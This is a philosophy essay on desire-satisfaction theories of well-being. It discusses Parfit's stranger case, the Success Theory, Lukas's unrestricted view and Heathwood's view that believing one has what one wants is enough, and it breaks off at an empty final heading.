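# Satisfied desires, felt satisfaction and the incentive to deceive

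## What it means for a desire to be satisfied and for a person to feel satisfied

Philosophers of well-being ask what makes a life go well for the person living it. One common answer is getting what you want. This can mean that the world is the way the person wanted it to be, or that the person is content because, as far as they can tell, it is. The two usually occur together, but when they don't, people disagree about which one benefits the person. The distinction also matters in practice because anyone whose reward depends on whether other people believe or say their desires are satisfied can sometimes increase that reward by changing what those people believe instead of giving them what they want.

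Suppose a woman wants her football team to win the World Cup final. She boards a long flight before kick-off, and the team wins while she is asleep. Her desire is satisfied, but she doesn't know it. Suppose instead that the team loses, but the passenger next to her misreads a message on his phone and tells her that they won, so she is delighted for the rest of the flight.

Describing what happened on those two flights takes four notions.

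- *Fulfilment* of a desire: the wanted state of affairs obtains, whether or not the person knows it.
- *Believed fulfilment*: the person believes that the wanted state of affairs obtains, truly or falsely.
- *Felt satisfaction*: the person's contentment at having what they want, which can rest on a false belief.
- *Reported satisfaction*: what the person says or signals about how satisfied they are, such as a rating, a survey answer or a thumbs-up.

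When philosophers write that a desire is "satisfied", they nearly always mean that it is fulfilled. On the standard view, as Shaw (2020) sets it out in *Desire and Satisfaction*, a desire is a relation between a person and a proposition (a claim that can be true or false). The desire is satisfied if and only if the proposition is true, and otherwise it is frustrated. The philosopher Agnes Callard says more simply, on the podcast Elucidations, that your desire is satisfied when it comes true. Neither definition mentions the person feeling anything or finding out that the desire has come true.

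### How the four come apart

*Desire satisfaction and its discontents* (Farokhi Kakesh, 2023) uses the example of the World Cup fan, without the aeroplane, to argue that a desire can be fulfilled without the person feeling satisfied. It also argues that a person can feel satisfied without the desire being fulfilled. Its example is a blindfolded eater who wants chocolate cake and gets something that tastes and smells exactly like it but isn't. The eater feels satisfied, but the desire for chocolate cake remains unfulfilled.

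What the fan and the eater have in common is a belief that is missing or wrong, so it helps to cross fulfilment with believed fulfilment:

| | She believes that her team won | She does not believe that her team won |
|---|---|---|
| **Her team won** | She has heard the true result | She is asleep, or someone has told her that they lost |
| **Her team lost** | The other passenger has misinformed her | She has heard the bad news, or has heard nothing |

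Nobody argues much about the woman who has heard the true result, or the one who has heard the bad news. The trouble is with the sleeper and the misinformed celebrant. (The right-hand column also runs together having no opinion and believing the opposite. That can matter: on Heathwood's theory, which makes welfare a matter of believing that you have what you want, only believing the opposite counts against you.)

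The table leaves out felt satisfaction because it doesn't follow automatically from belief. *Desire's Own Reasons*, a paper about what could count as a reason for wanting something, gives an everyday example. Someone can eat the ice cream they wanted, know that they're eating it, and still be disappointed, or they can go without it and find that they don't mind. The paper's broader claim gives feelings more weight than the standard view does. It holds that if someone keeps pursuing a thing that brings only disappointment, it would have been better to give up the desire. That seems right, but it's a point about which desires are worth having. The disappointed person's desire was still satisfied, because they got the ice cream they wanted.

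The feeling and the belief are the hardest pair to separate, since contentment at having what you want more or less presupposes thinking that you have it. The nearest case of the feeling without the belief is probably a vivid daydream, in which the fan pictures her captain lifting the trophy and feels some of that contentment while knowing that the match hasn't started.

Reports of satisfaction are much more loosely tied to whether a desire is fulfilled. Farokhi Kakesh's main character, Jamie, says he wants a Persian rug, meaning one for his living room floor, and his mother gives him a wall-hanging for his birthday. In the original, he protests. A more tactful Jamie would thank her and say it's exactly what he always wanted. He would then be reporting satisfaction even though his desire wasn't fulfilled, he didn't believe it was, and he wasn't content with the rug. The sleeping fan is the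 reverse case, because the fan's desire is fulfilled but the fan reports nothing.

*Getting what you want* (Grant and Phillips-Brown 2019) describes a case in which someone pursues a goal with no prospect of feeling satisfied. It answers a sceptic who accepts all the earlier cases but holds that people are really after the feeling. Suppose you want your name to live on after your death, and you work at it. You feel satisfied only when you believe you have reached a goal, never for having tried. You know that you won't find out whether you succeeded while you're alive, and that you won't feel anything once you're dead, but you keep working. The prospect of feeling satisfied can't explain why, but wanting your name to live on can. Grant and Phillips-Brown agree that people sometimes pursue feelings, but this one case is enough to refute the claim that they always do.

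People also call a desire "satisfied" when it ends in the normal way, as hunger does through eating. Shaw calls this normal termination and argues that it is separate from fulfilment, though the two are easy to confuse. The ending has to be normal because a pill that erased the desire to eat would end the hunger without satisfying it. A desire can also be fulfilled without ending in this way, as when a person with insatiable hunger is eating and still wants to eat.

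Distinguishing between a desire being satisfied and a person feeling satisfied clears up a puzzle about desires that lapse. Suppose Tom wants to eat, loses his appetite, and then eats anyway to avoid offending his host. What he had wanted came about, but it sounds wrong to say that his earlier desire was satisfied, because his hunger had already gone and eating couldn't bring it to its normal end.

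### Wanting something for its own sake

Nearly all desire theorists hold that satisfying a desire can make someone better off only if the desire is *intrinsic*, meaning that the person wants the thing for its own sake. A desire is *extrinsic*, or instrumental, if the person wants the thing only because of what they think it will lead to. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood (2006) describes wanting to turn on his CD player only because he wants to hear the Pixies. His desire to hear the band is intrinsic, and his desire to turn on the machine is extrinsic. If the machine lights up but no music comes out, he has gained nothing. Similarly, someone might want snow in the mountains purely for the sake of her ski trip. If she has to cancel the trip and it then snows, her desire is satisfied but does her no good.

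The restriction to things wanted for their own sake creates a difficulty. Heathwood's later survey, *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, describes a father who hopes to see As on his son's report card. If he sees them, it's natural to count this as good for him. But he may want the As only for what they'll lead to, in which case the restriction excludes a benefit that a desire theorist would like to keep.

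The distinction matters here mostly because it forces us to ask exactly what someone wants for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a writer who wants to write a great novel, which is different from wanting the *experience* of writing one. If she wanted only the experience, a convincing illusion would completely satisfy her desire, and there would be no gap between her desire being satisfied and her feeling satisfied. The two can differ when people want something beyond their own experiences, as they very often do.

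### Theories about minds and theories about the world

In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit sorted theories of well-being into three kinds, a division that is now standard. Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is the fulfilment of desires, with stronger desires generally counting for more. Objective list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people, but not because they bring pleasure or because anyone wants them.

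The distinction between *mental-state* and *state-of-the-world* theories matters more here. On a mental-state theory, two people with the same mental states are equally well off, whatever the world is like, while a state-of-the-world theory allows that one may be better off. For example, two fans on different planes each hear from a neighbour that her team has won. They are equally convinced and equally happy, but only the first fan's neighbour is right, and neither fan ever learns anything more. A hedonist has to say that the two are equally well off, but on the simplest desire theory the first fan is better off because her team won.

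The distinction between mental-state theories and other theories doesn't match Parfit's division into three kinds. Hedonism is a mental-state theory, but so is the view of some non-hedonists that only conscious states matter and that they can be valuable for reasons other than pleasure. Most desire theories aren't mental-state theories, because they require that a person actually get what they want. Heathwood's is, because on his view a false belief that you have what you want is as good for you as a true one.

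Why would anyone move from minds to the world in the first place? One reason is philosophical. Pleasure turns out to be a poor common currency, because, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wellbeing welfare utility and quality of life* has it, no one feeling runs through all the things that make a life go well. Another reason is measurement, and here economists led the way. Heathwood's survey traces the change. A.C. Pigou, writing in 1920, still thought that welfare consisted of states of consciousness, and he proposed to get at them indirectly, through the money people would pay for what they desired. Later economists kept the preferences and dropped the states of consciousness, so that getting what you prefer stopped being a *sign* of welfare and became welfare itself. Preferences also had the advantage that people reveal them by choosing. (Choices have a gap of their own, though.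 Someone who buys a convincing forgery makes the same choice as someone who buys the real painting.)

The intuition that satisfaction depends on what happens in the world, rather than on what a person feels, is strongest when someone loses out without knowing. In a passage from *Well-Being* (1986) that Heathwood quotes, James Griffin thinks he would be worse off if he were cheated out of an inheritance he never expected, even if he never found out. But Griffin also saw a problem in the same passage, which is that people desire many things that don't plausibly affect their own well-being. The standard example is Parfit's wish that a sick stranger recover.

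### Millie and the spoiled milk

So far, a desire has counted as fulfilled when what the person wants is true. Grant and Phillips-Brown think this is too simple. Suppose Millie is eating a chocolate chip cookie and says, "I want to drink some milk, but the milk in the refrigerator is spoiled." Nothing stops her from getting the milk, but she doesn't. If she drank it, it would be true that she was drinking milk, but would her desire be satisfied?

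Most people's reaction is "obviously not", but some philosophers dispute it. David Braun, for one, would say that a person in Millie's position has two desires, one for milk and one for *fresh* milk, and that the sour glass satisfies the first while leaving her dissatisfied. So Grant and Phillips-Brown don't rest their case on the reaction. They argue from what Millie is disposed to do:

1. If Millie has a desire that is satisfied in exactly the situations where she drinks milk, then she is disposed to do whatever she believes will result in her drinking milk.
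2. Millie wants to drink milk.
3. She is not disposed to do whatever she believes will result in her drinking milk, because she isn't disposed to drink the spoiled milk.

It follows that she wants to drink milk and yet has no desire that just any milk would satisfy.

One could deny the second premise by saying that Millie might be speaking loosely and, strictly speaking, want only fresh milk. Grant and Phillips-Brown compare her with Brigitte, who lives just outside the Paris city limits and tells people at a party in London that she lives in Paris. Brigitte has to take this back if someone presses her, but Millie has nothing to take back if someone asks whether she wants milk or fresh milk, because she wants both.

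One could also deny the third premise and say that Millie *is* disposed to drink the spoiled milk, but her desire not to be sick stops her. With milk this is hard to rule out, since sourness and nausea are obvious deterrents. A better example is Trina, who wants a tree planted by tonight to block her view of a neighbour's plastic copy of Michelangelo's *David*. The only trees she can get are bonsais. Planting one would be no trouble, and she has no objection to it, but she doesn't care whether she does. No competing desire explains why she does nothing.

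Farokhi Kakesh defends the simple definition by considering what the sentence "Millie wants to drink milk" reports. It could report a desire for anything that fits the words, or a desire for something narrower that only the context reveals. Millie's desire is clearly the second kind, so she never wanted spoiled milk, and the definition gives the right answer. This reply doesn't quite answer the argument above. Farokhi Kakesh rejects the third premise on the ground that Millie doesn't believe that spoiled milk would satisfy her desire, but the premise is about whether she believes that drinking it would be *drinking milk*, which she does.

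Still, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Grant and Phillips-Brown allow that Millie's desire is satisfied exactly when some more specific proposition is true, perhaps that she drinks fresh milk. But they deny that we can identify that proposition from the words "I want to drink milk". So a desire isn't always fulfilled when what someone says they want comes true, though it still seems to be enough that what they want, fully specified, comes true. Nobody in this debate has a method for specifying it fully, and Grant and Phillips-Brown leave open which ways of getting something count.

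Being content afterwards doesn't reliably show that a desire was satisfied, either. Suppose Jamie's partner brings home a rug in a different pattern from the one Jamie picked out, and Jamie is happy with it and stops wanting the other. Farokhi Kakesh concludes that Jamie's original desire was frustrated and that he formed a new, compromised desire, which the rug fulfilled. A footnote allows that Jamie may instead have been mistaken about what he wanted, and that any Persian rug would have done all along. The two cases would look the same to an observer, and perhaps to Jamie himself.

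## The stranger on the train and wishes that come true unknown to us

If Griffin is right that losing an inheritance can make him worse off without his ever knowing, then presumably unknown gains can make people better off too. The simplest desire theory, the unrestricted theory, implies this. On that theory, any desire that comes true makes the person's life go better, whatever it is about and whether or not the person hears of it.

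The best-known objection to this comes from *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix in Parfit (1984). Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has a disease believed to be fatal. He sympathizes and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again. The stranger later recovers, but Parfit never hears about it. Has the recovery made Parfit's own life go better?

The case philosophers usually call "the stranger on the train" has no train in it. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, traces the train to an earlier part of *Reasons and Persons*, where Parfit meets a different stranger and makes a different point, about desires that don't depend on our continuing to have them. Griffin also described a stranger on a train, in a book that Parfit had seen in manuscript. Later writers conflated these cases. For example, Forrester (2023),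 in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, introduces the case as the one on the train and then quotes the version without a train.

### The argument against the unrestricted theory

Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. On the unrestricted desire theory, the fulfilment of any desire a person has makes that person's life go better.
2. Parfit wants the stranger to recover, and the stranger recovers.
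3. So, on the unrestricted theory, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better.
4. The recovery does not make Parfit's life go better.
5. So the unrestricted theory is false.

The first premise just states the theory. The second is hard to deny if fulfilling a desire requires only that the wanted state of affairs obtains. Counting only intrinsic desires doesn't help either, because Parfit doesn't want the stranger's recovery as a means to anything.

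The problem remains even if getting something does you good only while you still want it. That condition might explain the stranger's case, since Parfit has probably forgotten the stranger by the time of the recovery. But Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, points out a difficulty with an example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. Someone wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime, and it is. The wish and the fact exist at the same time, but it's no easier to believe that the person is better off.

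That leaves the fourth premise, which Parfit defends only by saying that the alternative "is not plausible". Most philosophers have agreed with him, but they disagree about why the recovery does nothing for Parfit. Some say that his desire isn't about his own life (the own-life diagnosis), and others that he never learns that it is fulfilled (the ignorance diagnosis). There are other answers too. Yu, for instance, suggests that Parfit has a second desire, to know that the stranger has recovered, and that this one is frustrated. The own-life and ignorance diagnoses require different changes to the desire theory. A desire theorist who accepts the first should count fewer desires, while one who accepts the second can count them all but should add that people benefit from a fulfilled desire only if they know it is fulfilled.

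### Desires about one's own life

Parfit chose to count only desires about one's own life, a view he called the Success Theory. On this view, the stranger's recovery doesn't benefit Parfit because it isn't part of his life, and the same goes for the atoms. But the Success Theory isn't a mental-state theory, since many things people want for their own lives can go wrong without their noticing. Parfit's first example is the desire not to be deceived.

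He develops the idea with two exiled parents who can't communicate with their children and will never learn what happens to them. One exile wants his children's lives to go well. An avalanche kills one of his children, and on the Success Theory this isn't bad for him. The other exile worked at being a good parent by trying to give his children the right education, good habits and psychological strength. Their lives go badly, partly because of mistakes he made. The education he chose makes one of them unemployable, another has a breakdown, and another becomes a petty thief. He wanted very much to be a successful parent and wasn't one, so on the Success Theory he has had a worse life.

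The two exiles are equally ignorant, so anyone who accepts both verdicts can't think that ignorance settles these matters. But the verdict on the avalanche is hard to accept. In a passage that Lukas quotes, Griffin says that his children's prospering is one of his "central ends", on which the success of his own life will depend, but he doesn't say that he has to be the cause of it.

Suppose the second exile's children come to grief only after he has died. Parfit argues that, on the Success Theory, this is bad for him too. His death only ensures that he'll never know, and he was never going to know anyway. Someone who thinks the failure would be bad for him while he was alive in exile therefore has no good reason to think otherwise because he is dead.

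Parfit admits that it may be unclear what "about our own lives" excludes. If I want my life to be one in which all my desires come true, then every wish I have would seem to be about my life. The first exile could say that he wants to live the life of someone whose children do well. Parfit replies by appealing to a "Cambridge change", in which something new becomes true of an object without the object really changing. When Parfit cuts his cheek while shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet on which one more cheek was later cut, but nothing has happened to Confucius. In the same way, the exile's reworded wish isn't really about the exile.

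This works as a comparison, but not as a test. When the second exile's son fails to find work, nothing happens to the exile either. It only becomes true of him, far away, that he gave his son a useless education. If this counts as part of the exile's life and the avalanche doesn't, the reason must be what he did years earlier, and the distinction between real changes and Cambridge changes doesn't capture that.

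Lukas presses the same weakness. Suppose that Parfit had instead wanted to live *in a world where the stranger recovers*. Anyone who found the original wish irrelevant will find this one irrelevant too, though on its face it's a wish about his own life. Lukas concedes that this may look like a verbal trick. His complaint is that he knows of no plausible account of "about one's own life" that would rule it out, and that Success Theorists are the ones who owe us an account. Forrester adds that any account will leave borderline desires, and that a Success Theorist must then say how much good it does to fulfil those. (This seems to me the lesser worry. A lot of what is good for people is vague.)

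Mark Overvold had proposed a more precise restriction in 1980, while working on a different problem, about self-sacrifice. If getting what you want is always good for you, then someone who gives up everything for others because that's what she most wants to do hasn't made a sacrifice. (Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*, thinks that desire theorists can answer this objection.) Overvold's solution, as Heathwood reports it, was to count a desire only if the wanted state of affairs can't obtain at a time when the person doesn't exist. Wanting to be healthy counts, because nobody can be healthy without existing. Parfit's desire that the stranger recover doesn't count, because the stranger could recover even if Parfit no longer existed. The restriction also excludes benefits and harms after death, as Overvold wanted.

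Overvold's restriction is clear, but it has some odd results. It lets in the reworded wish, "I live in a world where the stranger has recovered", because that can't be true at a time when I don't exist. It also excludes what the second exile cared about most, at least if we word his desire as "My children are doing well because of how I raised them", since that can be true after I'm dead.

Heathwood's own objection is simpler and applies to both Parfit and Overvold. Many people want their team to win as strongly as they want most things for themselves. When the team wins, that seems to be a good thing in their lives, but the desire isn't about their own lives, so it doesn't count under either restriction. This is a problem for using the own-life diagnosis to explain the case of the fan who sleeps through the final. The diagnosis implies that she gets nothing from her team's victory, but it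 implies the same about a fan who watches every minute, apart from whatever good comes from enjoying it.

A more promising way to tell which wishes bear on a person's well-being is to ask what the person has done about them. In another passage that Lukas quotes, T.M. Scanlon agrees that wanting a distant star to have a certain chemical composition normally has nothing to do with your well-being. But he thinks it might if you were an astronomer who had devoted your life to a theory that the star's composition would confirm or refute.

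Lukas doesn't think this helps, and tells a longer story to show why. Parfit now makes the stranger's recovery one of his central ends. He offers the stranger some encouraging words, and a few days later, while enrolling in medical school so that he can do more, he chokes on a chicken bone and dies. Years later the stranger remembers the words, comes out of a suicidal depression, takes his medicine and recovers. Parfit has brought about what he intensely wanted, but he still never learns of it, and it doesn't affect anything he does or feels. Lukas asks why the recovery is relevant to Parfit's well-being now if it was irrelevant before.

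I think the answer is that Parfit has now saved someone's life, and it's not strange to think that his life went better than it would have if his words had come to nothing. But this is a problem for a desire theorist, because it sounds like a point about achievement, which someone could accept without thinking that desires matter at all. Griffin ended up with a similar view. In his entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he considers the wish that people in the twenty-fifth century flourish, and agrees that its coming true won't make his own life better. Requiring that a benefit enter a person's experience would exclude this wish, but so would an objective list theory, since accomplishment would be on the list and the flourishing of distant strangers wouldn't. An objective list theory would therefore count an unknown accomplishment and leave out an unknown recovery, but adopting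 it means giving up the desire theory.

### Cases that separate the two diagnoses

We can't use Parfit's original case to decide between the own-life diagnosis and the ignorance diagnosis, because his wish is about someone else and also comes true without his knowing. We need cases with only one of these features.

| | The person finds out | The person never finds out |
|---|---|---|
| **About the person's own life** | An author hears that his book has succeeded | An author never hears that his book has succeeded; someone cheats an heir of an unexpected inheritance; a parent's mistakes ruin his children's lives |
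| **Not about the person's own life** | Parfit hears that the stranger has recovered; a fan watches her team win | The stranger recovers; the number of atoms is prime |

Forrester thinks that Parfit becomes better off in the version where he does hear what happened to the stranger, and that someone who wanted the number of atoms to be prime would become better off on learning that it was. In each case the only change is that the person now knows, and the wish is no more about their own life than before. This favours the ignorance diagnosis.

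How strongly it does so is less clear, because good news is pleasant. Forrester himself appeals to the relief you would feel about the stranger. A Success Theorist can say that the relief is what benefits Parfit, and that wanting to feel relieved rather than anxious *is* a desire about his own life. To get around this, we would need a case where Parfit learns of the recovery and feels nothing, and then it's no longer obvious that he gains anything. (A false report would also bring relief. On Heathwood's theory that is enough, and Parfit gets nothing in the original case only because he never comes to believe that the stranger has recovered.)

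In Forrester's other case, the person is again unaware that his desire has been fulfilled, but this time the desire is about his own life. An author works for years on a manuscript and wants above all for people in his field to read it. He lives under a repressive regime, so he gives it to a confidant, who smuggles it abroad and publishes it. It's very well received, but the author never finds out. Forrester's intuition is that the author doesn't benefit. If that's right, the own-life diagnosis is incomplete, since the desire was about the author's own life and its fulfilment still did him no good.

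I find this intuition much less firm than the one about the stranger. The author handed over the manuscript because he cared about readers, and he got them. His case is also nearly the reverse of Parfit's second exile. Both men put years into something that matters enormously to them and never learn the result. Parfit thinks that the exile's unknown failure makes his life worse, and it would be odd to agree with that but deny that the author's unknown success makes his life better. So each philosopher has offered a case that supports their own diagnosis, and readers who disagree about one case will probably disagree about the other.

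To his credit, Forrester doesn't rest much on the intuition, and says that intuitions alone can't settle the matter. He argues that the author and the stranger can be explained in the same way, since in both cases the person doesn't know that their desire was satisfied, and that this saves us from having to work out which desires are about one's own life. Attempts to work that out have gone badly, so this is a real advantage, but only to someone who already thinks that the author gains nothing.

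The case of Griffin's heir seems to support the own-life diagnosis, since having the money, or not being cheated of it, is something he would want for himself. He also never expected the money, so we can't attribute the harm to disappointment.

The case is a flawed test, though, because the heir would have spent the money, and he'd have known about and enjoyed whatever he spent it on. Even a hedonist can therefore agree that the cheat left him worse off. Suppose instead that the inheritance would have gone into an account that nobody ever told him about, and that he would have died without touching it. Then it's much harder to see that he has lost anything by not having the money. It may still seem bad for him that somebody cheated him, and people who share that reaction have a reason to reject the ignorance diagnosis. But this harm is smaller and more disputable than the one the original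 example brings to mind.

It's also possible that both diagnoses are partly right, and that a fulfilled desire does a person no good only when it is *both* remote from her life and unknown to her. This would separate the stranger and the atoms from every other case in the table. It fits the fan who watches her team win, the failed parent and the cheated heir, and the only verdict it gets wrong is Forrester's about the author. But it looks tailored to these cases, and it still needs an account of which desires are about one's own life.

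### Accepting that the unknown recovery is a benefit

All of this assumes that the recovery does nothing for Parfit, which Lukas denies. On his theory, every fulfilled desire is good for a person and every frustrated one is bad, in proportion to its strength, and the value of a life is the sum. So the stranger's recovery makes Parfit's life go slightly better, and the stranger's death would have made it slightly worse. Lukas wants only to persuade people who already like desire theories that this objection isn't a good enough reason to restrict them.

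He argues in part that the view sounds worse than it is. His claim is that the combination of Parfit's wanting the stranger to recover and the stranger's recovering is good for Parfit, not the recovery by itself, and Parfit is clearly involved in that combination.

Kagan has a deeper reason to doubt that this could be enough. He argues that a person just is a body and a mind, so anything that benefits a person must make some difference to that person's body or mind. Suppose two worlds differ by a single distant atom, so that the total number of atoms is prime in one and not in the other. Someone who wants the number to be prime has exactly the same body and mind in both worlds, so on Kagan's view he is no better off in one than in the other. Kagan says he has no argument for the principle behind this, though he finds it "overwhelmingly plausible". If he is right, the second exile and the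 author are also unaffected, and the own-life diagnosis fails along with the unrestricted theory.

Lukas replies that well-being is how good a person's *life* is for him, and that a life isn't the same thing as a person. An exact duplicate of you, alone in an otherwise empty universe, would have no children or job, even if you have both. So two identical people can have different lives. Lukas thinks that the full story of a life should include what the person wanted and whether it came about. This is a good answer to Kagan's principle, but a less convincing defence of the atoms example, since a biographer would probably see no need to find out how many atoms there were.

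Lukas also needs to explain why nearly everyone thinks the benefit is zero. He says it is so small that people round it down to nothing. Over a lifetime a person has an enormous number of desires, perhaps millions, and most of the strong ones concern that person's own body, work, family and friends, so one wish about a stranger hardly registers. But Parfit did care, at least a little, whether the stranger recovered, and Lukas thinks this is a reason to say that the recovery matters a little to how Parfit's life went.

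I find this plausible for a mild wish, and Lukas does make the wish fairly mild when he fills in the details of the case, but in Parfit's version it was strong. The explanation also fails when a remote wish takes over someone's life. Forrester imagines a deranged physicist who is passionately committed to there being a prime number of atoms in the universe and runs experiments to try to make it so. He can never know whether he has succeeded. Forrester uses the case against von Kriegstein's theory that people benefit more from getting what they are more committed to, but it works just as well here. If the number happens to be prime, the unrestricted theory implies that the physicist has gained a great deal, and rounding can't explain our resistance to that.

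Lukas would probably say that the physicist is bizarre, not the theory. He says something like this about an imaginary man who has only two desires. He could also point to cases that the restrictions exclude. Suppose a man won his school's ping-pong championship years ago, now suspects that someone rigged it in his favour, and hopes that it was fair. Or suppose that Soviet soldiers abducted his great-aunt during the Second World War, and he desperately hopes that they didn't torture and murder her. He may never find out about either. Lukas thinks that his life is better if these hopes are true. On the ignorance diagnosis, neither can benefit him. On the own-life diagnosis, the ping-pong probably counts and the great-aunt probably doesn't, which is surely the wrong way round if only one counts. The unrestricted theory includes both because he cares about both, but caring is all it requires,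 so it has to include the physicist's atoms as well.

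## Heathwood's theory that believing you have what you want is enough

On Heathwood's theory, called subjective desire satisfactionism, a person benefits when she believes that she has what she wants, even if she doesn't have it. The theory counts all of her intrinsic desires, however remote. The physicist who hopes that the number of atoms in the universe is prime will never find out whether it is, so he gains nothing from being right. But if he convinces himself one evening that his experiments have shown that it is, he becomes much better off, whether or not the number is prime.

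The theory rests on two definitions. A *subjective desire satisfaction* occurs when a person has an intrinsic desire for something at a certain time and believes, at that same time, that it obtains. A *subjective desire frustration* occurs when she has the desire and believes that the thing doesn't obtain. The rest is arithmetic. A satisfaction is worth as much as the desire is intense, a frustration is worth the same amount with a minus sign, and the value of a life is the sum:

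welfare = (total intensity of desires believed fulfilled) − (total intensity of desires believed unfulfilled)

The sum does not depend on whether the beliefs are true. If the person has no opinion about whether she has what she wants, that desire neither adds to the sum nor subtracts from it.

### A short life, added up

Suppose Marta has only four intrinsic desires in her life, and all four last equally long. (The formula has no rule for weighing a desire that lasts decades against one that lasts a minute.) The intensities are invented. The last column gives the score for the same life on Lukas's theory, on which a desire counts for or against her depending on whether it is actually fulfilled.

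| What Marta wants | Intensity | What is true | What she believes | Score by belief | Score by fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her brother has forgiven her | 10 | He hasn't | He has | +10 | −10 |
| She plays in the town orchestra | 6 | She does | She does | +6 | +6 |
| Her old school has stayed open | 4 | It has | It has closed | −4 | +4 |
| A former neighbour is well | 3 | He is | She has no idea | 0 | +3 |
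| **Total** | | | | **12** | **3** |

Most of Marta's welfare, when scored by belief, comes from her false belief that her brother forgave her. If he had forgiven her, her score by fact would rise from 3 to 23, but her score by belief would stay at 12. If she learned the truth about all four things she wants, her score by belief would fall to 3, the same as her score by fact. The two theories always give the same score to a person who knows the truth about everything she wants, so their scores differ only when she is ignorant or mistaken about some of it.

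A friend who accepted this theory and cared only about Marta's welfare would tell her about the school and keep quiet about her brother. An adviser paid according to how satisfied she felt would do the same.

The table treats belief as all or nothing, but belief comes in degrees. In 2006 Heathwood suggested in a note that a satisfaction might be worth more the more confident the person is that they have what they want. In *Happiness and desire satisfaction*, a later paper about what happiness is, he doubts that being 51 per cent confident that your team won makes you even slightly happier. He tentatively requires outright belief, though he thinks the matter is hard to decide.

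### The stranger, the birthday music and the funeral

On Heathwood's theory, Parfit gets no benefit from the stranger's recovery, because he never comes to believe that it happened. He may even be worse off. If he still thinks about the stranger and wants him to recover, he probably assumes that the disease killed the man, and that belief makes Parfit's life worse even though his desire is satisfied. If he instead assumes that the stranger recovered, he is better off, and would be just as well off if the stranger had died.

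The theory also deals with changes of taste, which had led the philosopher Richard Brandt to give up on desire theories. Suppose a man has always wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party, but a week beforehand he starts wanting easy listening instead. If his past desires counted, decades of wanting rock and roll might outweigh a week of wanting easy listening, and his friends would benefit him by playing music he no longer wants to hear. On Heathwood's theory, they should play easy listening, because he'll want it on the day and playing it is the best way to make sure he thinks he's getting it.

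Still, for years he had wanted rock and roll at the party and believed he would get it, and that was good for him all along, even though nobody ever played any. Heathwood welcomes this result: "Optimistic anticipation is a good thing."

He treats wishes about what happens after death in the same way. While you are alive, it's good for you to believe that people will treat your body as you want. Once you're dead, nothing they do can make your life better or worse. We may still be obliged to carry out the wishes of the dead, but not because doing so benefits them. On this view, a deathbed promise does all its good when the dying person believes it, so an insincere promise is as good for her as a sincere one. Similarly, Parfit's second exile, whose children fail partly because of his mistakes, is no worse off unless he comes to believe that they have failed.

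These cases support only half of the theory. At most, they show that a fulfilled desire does nothing for someone who doesn't believe it is fulfilled, not that a false belief is as good as a true one. When Heathwood first introduces his solution to the stranger's case, he requires the person to be *aware* that her desire is satisfied, and nobody can be aware of something that isn't so. He weakens this to belief when he states the theory, and a footnote explains that he is starting with the simplest version. His doctoral dissertation, *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Heathwood 2005), is similarly ambiguous. It describes welfare as the "perceived satisfaction" of desire, and we don't usually say that people perceive things that aren't there. His account of pleasure provides a better argument for not requiring the belief to be true.

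### Pleasure as desire plus belief

Heathwood prefers Fred Feldman's account, on which pleasure is fundamentally the attitude of being pleased *that* something is the case. A massage, for example, is pleasant because the person is pleased to be feeling the sensations it produces. Heathwood rejects the view of some hedonists that pleasure is one particular sensation, partly because no single sensation is common to everything people enjoy. Also, someone who wants peace and quiet instead of that sensation, and gets it, can be perfectly satisfied with her life.

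Feldman treats this attitude as basic, but Heathwood analyses it. He holds that a person is intrinsically pleased that something is the case if and only if she intrinsically desires it and, at the same time, believes that it is the case.

Heathwood's analysis doesn't require the belief to be true, because pleasure doesn't seem to require it. Al Gore was delighted for a while because he wrongly believed he had won the 2000 election. It may be bad English to say that he was "pleased that he won", since the phrase suggests that he did win. But imagine two candidates who are equally ecstatic because each believes he has won. Only one of them is right, yet they are clearly in the same state of mind, and that state is what Heathwood means by pleasure.

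Heathwood explains pleasure in terms of desire, rather than the other way round, because you can't be pleased that something is so without believing that it is so. He holds that two separate attitudes couldn't be necessarily connected in this way, so pleasure can't be a basic attitude. If belief is part of pleasure, the connection is no more mysterious than the one between being a bachelor and being male.

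There are two obvious kinds of counterexample. Heathwood once wanted Froot Loops, a sugary cereal he had loved as a child, but hated them when he got some. He seems to have had the desire and the belief without the pleasure. He answers that he lost the desire as soon as he tasted the cereal, so he never wanted it while believing he was eating it. On another occasion his wife unexpectedly began to massage his shoulders while he was working, and he enjoyed it very much, although he hadn't wanted a massage. He says he started to want the sensations as soon as he noticed them.

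These replies rest on evidence about the desire other than whether he enjoyed himself, and without it they would be too convenient. He didn't take a second bite of the cereal, and if his wife had asked whether to keep going, he would have said yes. A third case is easier to answer. He wants to floss his teeth, knows he is flossing them, and takes no pleasure in it, but he wants to floss only for the sake of his teeth, and the analysis covers only intrinsic desires.

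Feldman later raised a harder version of the Froot Loops case, in which the desire is supposed to survive the disappointment. Heathwood replies with a similar story about a woman who searches for years for a chance to watch bossaball again and finds it on television in a foreign bar. At first she wants to watch and is happy, but she soon gets bored and wouldn't mind if someone changed the channel. There doesn't seem to be a moment in between when she still wants to be watching, knows that she is, and isn't at all happy about it. This reply is convincing for boredom, which usually does end the desire.

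On one hedonist theory, each pleasure adds its intensity to the value of a life and each pain subtracts from it. If the analysis is right, replacing "pleasure" with its definition turns this theory into subjective desire satisfactionism. Heathwood concludes that the best form of hedonism and the best form of the desire theory are the same theory, and that reaching it by two independent routes gives us an added reason to believe it.

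The routes are less independent than that suggests. A desire theorist reaches this view only by giving up the requirement that desires actually be fulfilled, and for many desire theorists that requirement was the reason for not being a hedonist. Heathwood partly concedes this when he says that the dispute over whether anything besides mental states matters may be exactly what divides desire theorists from hedonists.

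### A thoroughly deceived life

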